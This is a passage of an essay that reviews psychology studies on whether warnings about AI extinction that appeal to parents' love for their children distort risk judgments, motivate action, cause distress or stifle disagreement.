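Fessler and colleagues asked 609 married Americans aged 26 to 35 to imagine a strange man following them across a dark car park and then approaching. Parents pictured a bigger, stronger man than non-parents did, by about a third of a standard deviation, and parenthood accounted for roughly 2 percent of the variation in answers. But parents and non-parents gave similar ratings of how dangerous the man was and how violent his intentions were. Fessler and colleagues suggest that everybody found him too menacing for a difference to show,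 although the average ratings were only about 5 on a scale that went up to 9.

In one study of how threatening a man seemed, some parents imagined that their own small child was with them, and others imagined a neighbour's four-year-old. Whose child it was made no significant difference. People without children rated the man as more threatening when they imagined looking after the neighbour's child than when they imagined being alone. If the same holds for AI, which is very uncertain, appeals to the listener's own child may distort risk estimates no more than appeals to any child the listener feels responsible for.

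In a second study, Fessler and colleagues stopped 111 women on streets in Southern California, showed them a photograph of an angry face and told them it was a convicted criminal's mugshot. Mothers again pictured the man as larger and more muscular than other women did, although the two groups had similar grip strength and rated themselves about equally able to fight.

However, a long-term study found evidence against the idea that having a child makes the whole world look more threatening. *Temporal dynamics of interpersonal trust during the transition to parenthood* (Stavrova, Reitz and Evans, 2022) followed 387 Dutch people who had a first child, for up to twelve years, and compared them with similar people who stayed childless. Each year, a survey asked them to rate from 0 to 10 whether most people can be trusted. After the birth, the parents' trust rose by about 0.12 points a year, with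 no similar trend in the comparison group. The question was about people in general, so these parents may still have grown warier of strangers near their children.

### Babies, puppies and a brown couch

Other researchers have tried to arouse protective feelings in people who may not have children. The theory is that caring for the young includes guarding them, so the sight of a baby should make adults more alert even when there is nothing to fear.

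In *Brief Exposure to Infants Activates Social and Intergroup Vigilance*, Cheon and Esposito (2020) randomly assigned 404 Americans to look at ten faces of babies, men, women or puppies, then asked how dangerous they thought the world was. The baby group gave the lowest average danger rating, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Within that group, the people who felt most warmly towards the babies thought the world more dangerous. Cheon and Esposito did not find this pattern again when they tested 253 students in Italy.

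The Italian students showed more bias against Arabs and undocumented immigrants after seeing white babies than after seeing Arab or Asian ones, but not significantly more than after seeing puppies. Cheon and Esposito conclude that babies' faces make people more vigilant, but caution that some of their results were not statistically robust. Neither study found an overall effect on belief in a dangerous world, the measure closest to an estimate of risk.

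*Does Caring Breed Contempt?* (Hofer, Lai and colleagues, 2024), a larger project of eight studies with 1,790 people, tested whether protective feelings make people judge wrongdoing more harshly. In one study, students looked at puppies and kittens in need of a home, or at furniture with captions such as "Brown couch needs a home". In six others, people wrote about a time they had looked after a small child, or about something else, such as a class project. Participants then rated how wrong various acts were, such as a chef not washing his hands after using the bathroom. Pooling the seven randomised experiments gave no compelling evidence that protective feelings changed these judgments.

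These were moral judgments, not estimates of danger, and most of the participants were students without children. However, Hofer and colleagues also describe two tests of the reminder that Eibach and Mock used, the question "Are you a parent?" An earlier experiment on 34 parents found that the question made them harsher about odd but harmless behaviour, such as having horns grafted onto one's skull. When other researchers put it to 350 parents, it had no effect on their moral judgments. The reminder might still affect how much danger parents see, but critics of the appeal shouldn't treat that as settled.

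The failure of weak reminders shouldn't reassure defenders too much either, because it is little evidence of what a strong one would do. A question on a form is a much weaker reminder than asking a mother to imagine her son's death.

### Danger and disapproval

There is better evidence that moral disapproval raises estimates of danger to children. Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016), in *No Child Left Alone*, ran six studies with 1,501 participants in all, according to Scientific American. Participants read stories in which a parent was away from a child for a while and rated the danger to the child from 1 to 10. The stories differed only in whether an accident kept the parent away or the parent had left on purpose to work, volunteer for a charity, relax or meet a lover.

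Econlib (2016), an economics site that quotes the paper at length, gives an average danger rating of 6.99, and the most common answer was 10. People thought the child was in less danger when the separation was accidental, and in more danger when they found the parent's reason less acceptable. The publisher Macmillan's teaching blog reports that in one of the stories, the average was 5.47 after an accident and 8.28 when the mother was meeting her lover.

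The child's situation was the same each time. If anything, deliberate absences should be safer, because a parent who plans to leave can buckle a baby in securely, park in the shade or give an older child a phone. So this experiment, unlike the ones on reminders, shows that people's risk judgments were wrong and in which direction.

In one experiment, the researchers also asked whether the mother had done something wrong, because they expected the bias to shrink if people could express their disapproval separately. "But just the opposite happened," Thomas says in UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016), and disapproval inflated the risk estimates even more.

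Some of Econlib's readers thought the participants were reasoning sensibly. They argued that a mother who leaves a child alone to meet a lover may be careless in other ways, so her reason is some evidence about the danger. Another reader replied that by this logic a mother who was volunteering ought to seem especially careful. The participants' defenders also suggested that a deliberate absence sounds more like a habit than an accidental one does. A habit would be a good reason to worry about the child's future, but the participants were judging the danger during that one absence. *What's Wrong is Wrisky*, a later master's thesis by Relihan-Johnson, also concluded that moral intuitions bias people's perception of risk.

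These participants were judging the risk to somebody else's child, and they were misled by disapproval rather than parental love. The finding therefore bears most directly on the innocent-children appeal. Listeners who are outraged that nobody asked the children for their consent may overestimate the odds of extinction. Asking them to consider the ethics and the odds separately may not help. The bias can presumably also run the other way, so that people who admire AI companies for trying to cure diseases underestimate the danger of what those companies build.

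### How bad and how likely

A father could also estimate a risk accurately and then fail to use the estimate. Sunstein calls this probability neglect, in which people who feel strongly about an outcome react to how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is.

The classic evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), which asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of the shock was 1 percent and $10 if it was 99 percent, so making the shock 99 times as likely raised the price by less than half. When the threat was losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18, which follow the odds much more closely.

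A parent who responded to AI in this way might quote Hubinger's figure correctly but act as if he had never heard it. Asking what he would do if the figure were a hundredth as large might reveal the problem, though asking for his estimate wouldn't.

Rottenstreich and Hsee also offered people a choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most preferred the money when they were sure to get whichever they picked, but the kiss when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting their pick. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a large project that retested well-known psychology findings. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* records a failed replication, with a very small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08). Klein and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the shock, which is more like a parent's fear than the kiss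 is.

The evidence on related questions is no firmer. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* lists only one replication of the claim that strong feeling makes people less sensitive to amounts, and its results were mixed. Alempaki and co-authors tested whether recalling a good or bad experience changes how much risk people take, using more than 1,900 participants. They found no systematic effect and no sign that fear made people cautious, although people who felt better did take more risks.

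Vividness may also affect how likely people think an event is. In an experiment John Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the upcoming American presidential election thought his victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a made-up disease. Students who read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, came to think they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague symptoms that were hard to picture came to think it less likely.

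The loss in the own-child appeal is painfully easy to picture, but the events that would lead to it are hard to imagine. A mother who tries to work out how a computer program could kill her son may give up and conclude that it couldn't happen. So an appeal that dwells on the child might raise her estimate of the risk, while one that asks her to picture the mechanism might lower it, and neither would teach her how likely extinction is. Both experiments are decades old, though, and participants in neither one were asked to imagine harm to their own child.

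### When parents are right to worry more

Sometimes children are in more danger than adults, and then a parent who worries more is better informed. In *Gender and life-stage dependent reactions to the risk of radioactive contamination*, Rasmussen, Ewald and Sterner (2020) asked 2,291 Swedes to imagine that the authorities had cleaned up fallout from a nuclear accident in their neighbourhood. People with children at home worried slightly more about remaining radiation than people without (3.57 against 3.42 on a five-point scale). They were also less inclined to stay, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors.

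Rasmussen and colleagues think parents may be "quite right" to keep worrying about radiation after being told that measurements show it to be harmless. They cite estimates that a newborn girl's lifetime risk of cancer from the radiation is 4.5 times that of a 30-year-old woman on equally contaminated ground. The girl's added risk would be 5.4 percent at a level of contamination below the limit for compulsory evacuation after Chernobyl and Fukushima. A rule that treats everyone alike can therefore leave babies in danger, and their parents have more reason than most people to notice.

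This defence of parents does not fully apply to AI. If a superintelligence killed everyone, a four-year-old and her grandfather would both die if they were alive at the time. She is more likely to be alive then, especially if it happens decades from now. But the extra years she would lose are a reason to give the outcome more weight, not to think it more probable.

There is good reason to expect parents to give more weight to a risk to their child than to the same risk to themselves. Rasmussen and colleagues summarise several surveys of what parents would pay to protect each. In one, the average mother would pay more to spare her child a mild illness than to spare herself. In another, about a life-threatening illness, mothers and fathers would both pay much more for their children than for themselves or other adults. In a third, parents would pay about twice as much for a child as for themselves.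 The gap narrowed as the child grew up, and parents in larger families would pay less.

Suppose a mother would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death from herself, and $200 to remove the same risk from her son. The difference reflects how much she values his life, not a mistake about the risk. If she thinks a sacrifice is worth making to remove a 2 percent risk to her own life, she should think the same sacrifice is worth making to remove a 1 percent risk to his. Extinction would kill them both, so on these figures she has three times as much to lose from it as if she considered only herself. She could reasonably support limits on AI that a childless neighbour rejects, even if they agree on the probability of extinction.

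Giving a child's safety more weight may not fully explain why parents say they would pay more to protect the child. The mother might distrust the survey's figure and believe that her son is more fragile than she is. She might also name $200 whether the reduction in risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, which would be probability neglect. If she really values her son's safety more than her own, she should pay more for either reduction than she would for herself, and far more for the larger reduction than for the smaller one.

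### An unprecedented danger

Of the three possible effects, the greater weight that parents give to harm has the most consistent support, and it is the one that needs no defence. Evidence that parental feeling itself raises estimates of danger is weaker, and the clearest demonstration of a biased estimate involves disapproval of other people's parenting. There is almost no evidence about effort. None of these experiments recorded whether protective feelings made people look for more information or compare sources. The closest is a 2009 experiment by Sherman, Haidt and Coan, in which people who had just seen pictures of puppies and kittens did better at the children's game Operation. That result shows greater physical care, but it does not show that people would read both sides of an argument about AI.

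Effort probably matters more with AI than with everyday dangers. Parents know something about car parks and babysitters from experience, and can look up how often children come to harm. They have no experience of superintelligence and no accident figures for it, so most of them have to rely on someone else's estimate. Those estimates range from LeCun's, which is close to zero, to Yudkowsky's, which is close to certainty. The shifts in the experiments look small compared with that gap, although a rating on a nine-point scale doesn't translate into a probability. Parental feeling could therefore have its largest effect, good or bad, when parents decide whom to believe.

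Frightened parents have a strong motive to choose a reassuring expert, so they won't necessarily choose the most frightening one. Stavrova and colleagues suggest that new parents may come to trust people partly because they have to rely on babysitters, teachers and school bus drivers, and want to believe that these people are trustworthy. Parents who can do very little about AI may want just as badly to believe that the experts who predict extinction are wrong.

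A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate the three effects. Researchers would ask half of a large group of parents to think about their own child and the other half to think about something neutral. Each parent would then read a forecast that put the chance of extinction at 10, 1 or 0.1 percent, chosen at random. The researchers would ask what the parents now believed the chance to be and what they would give up to halve it, then offer them articles by believers and sceptics and record which ones each parent opened. If thinking of a child raised the sacrifice in proportion to the stated risk, without changing parents' estimates or narrowing their reading, it would be hard to argue that it distorted their judgment. If parents offered the same sacrifice at 0.1 percent as at 10 percent, or opened only the articles that agreed with the forecast, critics would have evidence of distortion,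 which they now lack.

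## What these messages do to the people who hear them

Campaigners who ask parents to think of their children hope the thought will make them act. The experiment that comes closest to testing this was about climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), American parents of children aged 15 or under read about two versions of 2050, one in which most of the public had backed a package of climate policies and one in which most had rejected it. Some parents, chosen at random, read both versions as a bulleted factual report. Others read them as letters from a stranger living in 2050. The rest entered their own child's name, age and home town, picked a picture, and received two letters that an AI model had written in the voice of that child as an adult.

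In the sample letters, the child is Pat, who is 35 and lives in Boston. In the hopeful future, Pat married the year before under trees planted in the 2030s. In the grim one, the wedding had to be indoors because of bad air, and a fire had destroyed the forest where Pat had hoped to marry.

Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for the people of 2050 than the report did, but the child's letters had no more effect than the stranger's. On a seven-point scale, empathy averaged 5.28 after the report, 5.90 after the stranger's letters and 5.81 after the child's. Support for the climate policies was almost identical in the three groups, at 5.78, 5.78 and 5.73. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. About 46 percent did so after the report, 50 percent after the stranger's letters and 51 percent after the child's. Differences that small could easily be due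 to chance.

The comparison has a serious weakness. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 who had clicked through both versions of 2050. That left 659 parents who read the report, 515 who read the stranger's letters and 480 who read the child's. If the groups started out about equal, roughly four-fifths of the parents given the report got through both versions, compared with three-fifths of those given letters from their child. Many parents probably gave up on the letters because they were much longer.

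Random assignment doesn't keep groups comparable if people drop out of them unevenly. Parents who finish two long letters may be more patient than parents who skim two lists, or keener on climate policy. Extra keenness would have made the letters look more effective than they were, yet the letters still didn't raise support. However, the parents most upset by the letters may have been the ones who stopped reading, and nobody knows how they would have responded. Powdthavee and colleagues announced their rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to get a particular answer, but announcing it doesn't make the groups comparable. Support also had little room to rise, since it was already close to 6 out of 7 among parents who read the report.

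After either kind of letter, parents thought the good future was less likely than the readers of the report did (4.29 and 4.40, against 4.70). Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the finding is tentative. If warnings about AI had the same effect, they would undermine their own purpose, because parents have no reason to campaign unless they believe campaigning might work.

Pat is alive at 35 in both letters, which is a large difference from the appeal. The letters also didn't measurably increase parents' fear or guilt about climate change. The experiment is therefore evidence about adding a parent's own child to a message, but not about frightening parents with the child's death. Parents who were more afraid of climate change did support the policies more, which doesn't support critics' view that fear only paralyses people. But these parents may have been more afraid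 because they already cared about the issue.

### Reading a letter and writing one

Powdthavee and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments that had given good reason to expect a better result. Fornwagner and Hauser (2022) found that parents invested substantially more in climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. Syropoulos and colleagues (2023) found that writing a letter to a future child led people to give more to environmental causes than general messages did. In a study covering 63 countries, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) found that letters to future generations were among the most successful ways to raise support for climate policy.

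These results don't contradict the later one, because the participants were doing something different. A father whose daughter is watching him may be generous because he wants her good opinion, and a leaflet can't reproduce that motive. People who write a letter to the future have to work out for themselves what they want to say, whereas Pat's parents only read what a computer had written. Those parents rated the realism of their child's letters at an average of 4.55 on a seven-point scale, not much above the midpoint.

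*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) gives some support to the idea that writing matters. It presents software that takes a person's description of their circumstances and drafts the start of a story in which some event disrupts their life. The person then continues the story, taking or ignoring suggestions that appear as they write.

In the first of two experiments, with 1,007 adults, one group imagined and wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. A comparison group read a story about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new treatment. The writers felt the issue was closer to their own lives than the readers did, by about a third of a standard deviation. The second experiment, with 894 people, used a cyberattack on satellites as the event. The writers again felt closer to the issue than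 people who read an expert's account of such an attack, by almost exactly the same amount.

Their views on policy changed less reliably. Writing about satellites raised support for protecting them by about half a standard deviation more than reading did. Writing about the delayed appointment raised support for science funding by only 0.16 standard deviations. Those writers were not significantly more supportive than people who had used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. In that experiment, writing changed the views of people who knew little about science funding but hardly affected anyone else's.

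Superintelligence is unfamiliar to most parents, so a story they wrote about their own family might change their views a lot. But extinction is far worse than a satellite failure, which is a nuisance that people survive. A ban on training large AI models is also more contentious than protecting satellites, which sounds like a sensible precaution to almost everybody.

### Extinction as an opening message

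Most research on AI warnings compares warnings about different subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously and want the public to demand safeguards against it, so they are unlikely to have hoped for this result.

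The paper's finding about children does not show that appeals to children work in extinction advocacy, because the paper discusses danger to children as one of the harms that AI is already doing. Its main example is the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. The London marchers who shouted that they didn't trust Meta with their children were not talking about extinction either.

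Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction is a weak message. People dismiss reminders of death to defend themselves, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience. Appealing to a parent's own child should make the danger feel more personal. But it doesn't correct the underestimate of exponential growth, and it probably makes people more defensive, because a child's death is even harder to think about than one's own. So this theory doesn't predict whether mentioning the child would help.

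Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public ignores talk of extinction, pointing out that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement about it in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until the press reported on suicides in August 2025. But ten months after their paper appeared, Coxon's post reached an enormous audience. People evidently don't always ignore the subject, even if few who saw the post went on to join a campaign.

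A British trial produced a similar ranking. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI in March 2026 and measured how willing they then were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index is probably relative, since the top subject scored exactly 100, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act.

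Such rankings also go out of date. The essay mentions that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when a scandal over fake nude images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, was at its height. The trial took place six months before insiders' warnings about extinction filled the news, so the order might be different now. A more basic problem is that messages which work in an experiment may not work in a real campaign. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's request on Manifund for money to run such tests, lists this risk first.

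People can also be wrong about what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* quotes the researcher Shreedhar, whose team asked people what sort of climate message would motivate them. They said a gentle and polite one. When the team tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones about local floods did better. This gives some support to the view that warnings should be alarming and personal. But Shreedhar also recommends telling people what to do, and warnings that AI may kill people's children often don't include any such advice.

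People can also believe that AI might cause extinction without worrying much about it. *Effective AI Outreach* cites an older American survey in which 22 percent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while fewer than 10 percent worried a lot about AI in everyday life. A simpler explanation than that these people hadn't grasped what they believed, as a defender of the appeal could say, is that 50 years is a long time and most people don't spend their days worrying about something they can't affect.

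### What warnings do to beliefs

Warnings that don't get people to act can still change what they think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 Americans and Britons, in which some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Two of the experiments measured how capable participants thought AI was of causing a catastrophe. Those who saw these headlines rated it about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than those who saw no headlines.

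Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such headlines distract people from the damage AI is already doing, as critics like Lennard complain. They found no consistent sign of this. Participants thought bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments can't show whether the same holds for a newspaper or a parliament, where time spent on extinction does reduce the time left for other issues.

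Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts. They tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little effect. To check that reading could change anyone's opinion, they also gave 97 people extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks, a condition they called "Doomsday". Afterwards, these readers had less faith in safety testing and thought AI was worse for society. The results were inconclusive on whether they had become more afraid of humans losing control.

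Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with those the same readers gave before reading. The questions about safety testing were different before and after, so part of the change in those answers may come from the difference in questions. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more reliable.

In the March 2026 survey at Harvard, the change in the audience's views is more interesting than their high starting point. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes before the audience had its turn. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives results for the 89 people, out of roughly 180 present, whose before and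 after answers could be matched. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised theirs and nobody lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody raised theirs and 2 lowered it. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers than anyone else, by 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale.

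A critic will worry that people could become so much surer in an hour about a question on which specialists disagree enormously. A defender can reply that the newcomers had heard real arguments, with objections, and that learning something is a good reason to change one's mind. The survey can't settle this because it had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also wrote the report on their own event.

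### Getting people to sign

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues studied what makes people act by having chatbots persuade British adults to sign real petitions. The petitions covered subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and child poverty, but not AI. The second of their two experiments, which had 9,950 participants, compared eight strategies. In the emotional strategy, the chatbot used vivid images, asked people to imagine being in a victim's position, and stressed injustice. Appeals to children and parental love work in a very similar way. In another strategy, the chatbot supplied facts about the issue.

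All eight strategies raised the share of people who signed, by between 16 and 24 percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Combining every technique did best, followed by helping people plan when and how they would sign, and then by leading them through a series of small commitments. The emotional strategy was not among the top three, and did slightly worse than planning. This should reassure campaigners who are tempted to upset parents because they think nothing else will get signatures.

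Of the eight strategies, supplying facts was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. There was no sign that strategies that changed more minds also got more signatures, though eight is a small number to judge from. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with the petition. A campaign that frightens parents and measures its success by signatures could therefore appear to succeed without persuading anyone.

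The first experiment contains one hint that people may make more effort for children. Participants could raise money for the organisation behind their petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those the chatbot had tried to persuade clicked slightly more. When Hackenburg and colleagues left out the petition on child poverty, this difference was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a single petition that differed from the others in many ways.

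None of these researchers tested the appeal itself. Trippenbach and colleagues treated extinction and children as separate themes, and the children in Powdthavee's letters lived to adulthood. Their results don't show that combining a strong theme with a weak one produces a fairly strong appeal. A mother who hears that AI may kill her son might respond as people do to stories about chatbots and teenagers, or she might shut the thought out, as many seem to do with extinction. To find out, researchers would have to give some parents a forecast of extinction that mentions their children, give others the same forecast without the children, and compare their responses.

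### Distress from the message and distress from the news

A message that changes nobody's behaviour can still hurt people. A mother who hears Hubinger's estimate for the first time will probably be upset, however gently someone tells her. If the forecast is reasonable, that distress comes from the news itself, and she could avoid it only by not knowing.

A message does additional harm if it upsets a mother more than the news warrants. She might read that her son is going to die, when the forecaster thinks he will probably be fine. Or the wording might be accurate, but the campaign keeps sending her pictures of empty cots long after she has understood the point. One way to separate this extra distress from what the news warrants is to ask how she would have felt if someone who wanted nothing from her had told her the same forecast plainly.

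Warnings about AI can distress people even when they don't appeal to children. Kinder was reading insiders' posts about extinction, not a campaign aimed at mothers, when she stopped on the walk home from school. One commenter on Julia Wise's *Raising children on the eve of AI*, an essay by a parent who thinks the danger is real, hopes to have children with his or her girlfriend. The girlfriend had become very anxious while listening to a podcast about AI, and the commenter now tries not to bring the subject up. Another commenter, whose first child was three months old, described wanting to give her a good world and feeling unable to, "a psychological weight I didn't anticipate before." These people seem to have thought of children unprompted. Removing every mention of children from campaigns would spare some parents, but many would still be distressed.

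A few anecdotes can't show how common this is, and none of the experiments on AI warnings checked later on how participants were sleeping. The letters from future children at least did no obvious damage, since the parents who read them were only slightly less relaxed about climate change than those who read the report. But those letters described smog and a spoiled wedding rather than anyone's death.

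The figures for climate change are much larger. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59 percent were very or extremely worried about it, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their government was failing to respond.

The survey doesn't show how much of the distress came from the way people talk about the climate. Some of the respondents will have lived through floods and heatwaves, and would have had reason to worry even if no campaigner had ever spoken to them. Nobody has experienced extinction by AI, so young people learn about it almost entirely from other people. This gives those people more responsibility for how they talk about the danger, but it doesn't make them responsible for the danger itself.

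A warning may distress people less if it comes with something useful to do. The survey's link between distress and perceived government inaction is weak evidence for this, because unhappy people may also judge their governments more harshly. Having something to do could also add to the distress if, for example, a father comes to feel that his daughter's life depends on how many letters he writes to Congress.

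### What to tell a child

An adult frightened by a warning can at least vote, give money or change jobs, but a seven-year-old frightened by the same warning has none of these options. Campaigners who speak on behalf of children may not think of them as an audience, but children see posters and hear the television.

Wise says she tells her own children "not a lot" about AI. One daughter became interested in human extinction after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to look out of the window for approaching asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about the danger from AI, but the children can't really imagine anything worse than the COVID pandemic. Wise thinks they are more worried about climate change and the loss of the panda's habitat, because they have heard about those from people outside the family.

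If Wise is right about the reason, parents will have less control over this as extinction becomes an ordinary subject in the news. A child who asks about it needs a true answer she can cope with. A parent who puts the risk at 10 percent can honestly say that some people are worried, that it will probably be all right, and that a lot of grown-ups are trying to make it safer. A parent who accepts Yudkowsky's forecast has no answer that is both honest and comforting. The commenter with the new baby thought that protecting a child's wellbeing while being honest about believing that extinction is imminent was one of the big open problems for parents like them.

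### Whether to have a child

In Hickman's survey, 39 percent of the young people said climate change made them hesitant to have children. The research on warnings has no comparable figure for AI, but AI also makes some people uneasy about having children. Roher raised the question with his interviewees in *The AI Doc*, and some of the mothers who spoke to CNN wondered what it had meant to bring children into this world.

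Wise argues that even a serious risk of extinction does not make it unfair to have a child, because a reasonably happy life that ends early is better for the person who lives it than never being born. Most children seem to her to be having a good time by about age one, so she thinks another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having. She and her partner asked their older children, who said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

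Children with loving parents could be expected to say that, and Wise admits there is little good data on how happy children are. She also assumes that the worst outcome is death, and says she hasn't thought through the possibility of a future worse than not existing. One commenter said it is never fair to have children, because all of them will die. Another replied that nobody can consent to being born, but that much of parenting happens without a child's consent anyway.

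Some philosophers doubt that existing can be better for someone than never existing, since a person who never exists can't miss out. Wise's conclusion can still hold if they are right, because it needs only the weaker claim that parents don't wrong a child by giving the child a short, enjoyable life. On that view, even parents who fully accept the forecast in Harris's high-school remark could reasonably have a baby.

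Parents would also have to live with the fear. A couple might decide that they couldn't bear to raise a child while expecting to lose her. That wouldn't be an ethical mistake, though they might be misjudging the odds. On Hubinger's estimate, the chance that AI kills a baby born now before she turns eighteen is about 17 percent. A couple who stay childless because of that figure are responding to the estimated risk. But if someone who believed only the 17 percent figure told them that children born now will not grow up, and they stay childless as a result, they have given up a child because of a claim the speaker didn't believe. A woman who decides at 41 not to have a child may be unable to have one if she later changes her mind.

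Wise tells of a friend whose parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether they could have a child when there might be a nuclear war. The priest said yes. If he had said no, they would have given up having a child because of a war that never happened, although neither they nor the priest could have known that at the time.

Wise treats the choice of whether to have children as a separate question for people whose work might reduce the danger from AI, because raising children takes time. She accepts that some of them may care more about the work than about having a family, and that others may put their own lives first. But she thinks it would be corrosive if people in the field came to see not having children as a sign of dedication.

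Wise tries to raise the children she already has in ways that make sense whether or not they grow up. She doesn't want to be "a crackpot who fails to prepare my children" for a fairly normal future, so they still go to school. But she also tries to live as if life might be short, with more hugs and more travel, even when a trip means missing lessons.

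## Whether the appeal leaves room for disagreement

Suppose a mother tells a school meeting that there is a one-in-ten chance of AI killing her son before he grows up, and asks the other parents to support a ban on superintelligence. One father believes her figure but thinks the new medicines and higher incomes he expects from AI are worth the risk. The mother has said nothing false and hasn't told anyone to keep quiet. But to disagree, the father would have to tell her that the benefits justify a one-in-ten chance of her son's death, and few people would say that to a mother. If he says nothing, the other parents never hear his argument and may assume that everyone agreed.

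He could more easily dispute the forecast. Telling her that the chance is nearer one in a thousand might sound dismissive, but it would at least be good news. People who accept that there is some danger but want to weigh it against something else are the most likely to stay silent.

### Johnny and the million dollars

Psychologists call a comparison like the father's a taboo trade-off. It weighs something people hold sacred, such as a child's life, against an ordinary good such as money, and people find it offensive even to consider. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock give the example of asking parents how much money their children are worth. Parents find the question immoral as well as hard to answer.

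*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) tested how people judge somebody who makes such a comparison. Its 228 participants read a story about Robert, a hospital manager, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In one version, saving Johnny would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries to attract good doctors. In another, there was only one liver, and Robert had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly and easily, and others read that he needed a lot of time and thought.

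People were angrier with Robert when he kept the money, but they also thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide to save Johnny. On a scale from 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 1.51 when he chose Johnny over the money straight away and 3.43 when he made the same choice slowly. When he had to choose which of two sick boys would get the only liver, outrage was lower if he took his time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). Participants were most willing to sack Robert or end a friendship with him when he thought for a long time and then kept the money.

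Somebody who argues that faster economic growth justifies a 10 percent risk of extinction is in much the same position as Robert with his million dollars. Even if they decide that the risk is too high, other people may think less of them for having had to work it out. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people who put a price on their children seem unfit to be parents in the eyes of others. A parent therefore best protects their reputation by immediately supporting a worldwide ban on training large AI models, even though such a ban needs a great deal of thought.

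The father at the meeting could avoid much of this by talking about medicines and leaving out incomes. He would then be comparing lives with lives, which people respect when it is done carefully. The distinction is partly one of wording. Even the version with the million dollars set one life against others, since better equipment and doctors would presumably have saved some of the hospital's other patients, but participants seem to have seen only the money. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports that well-chosen words can make a trade-off seem less taboo, while adding money can make things worse. People who regarded Iran's nuclear programme as sacred were angrier about a proposed deal when it included $40 billion for Iran. An AI company that offered frightened parents a share of its profits might anger them in a similar way.

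Johnny's story contains no probabilities, however, and parents routinely accept small risks to their children for ordinary benefits, such as a drive to the beach. A listener who responds to "your child will die" by mentioning economic growth sounds like Robert keeping the money. If the campaigner instead says "there's a 1 percent chance", the same listener sounds more like a parent planning a drive, though the risk is far greater. Nobody has tested whether stating a probability weakens the taboo in this way.

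Not everyone shares the taboo, either. In another of the experiments, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling things such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt orphans. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but the libertarians, of whom there were only 12, were hardly annoyed. A technologist with similar views might not understand why a calculation that seems routine to him sounds monstrous to a parent.

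Hanselmann and Tanner propose in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can also make a decision easier for the people who hold them, because they refuse to trade those values off at all. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* likewise says that such values "erase the hardest part of any decision". A mother may therefore find it easy to support a ban because she has never considered the harm it could do. If the ban delays a treatment, patients will still be harmed.

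### Politics in the name of the Child

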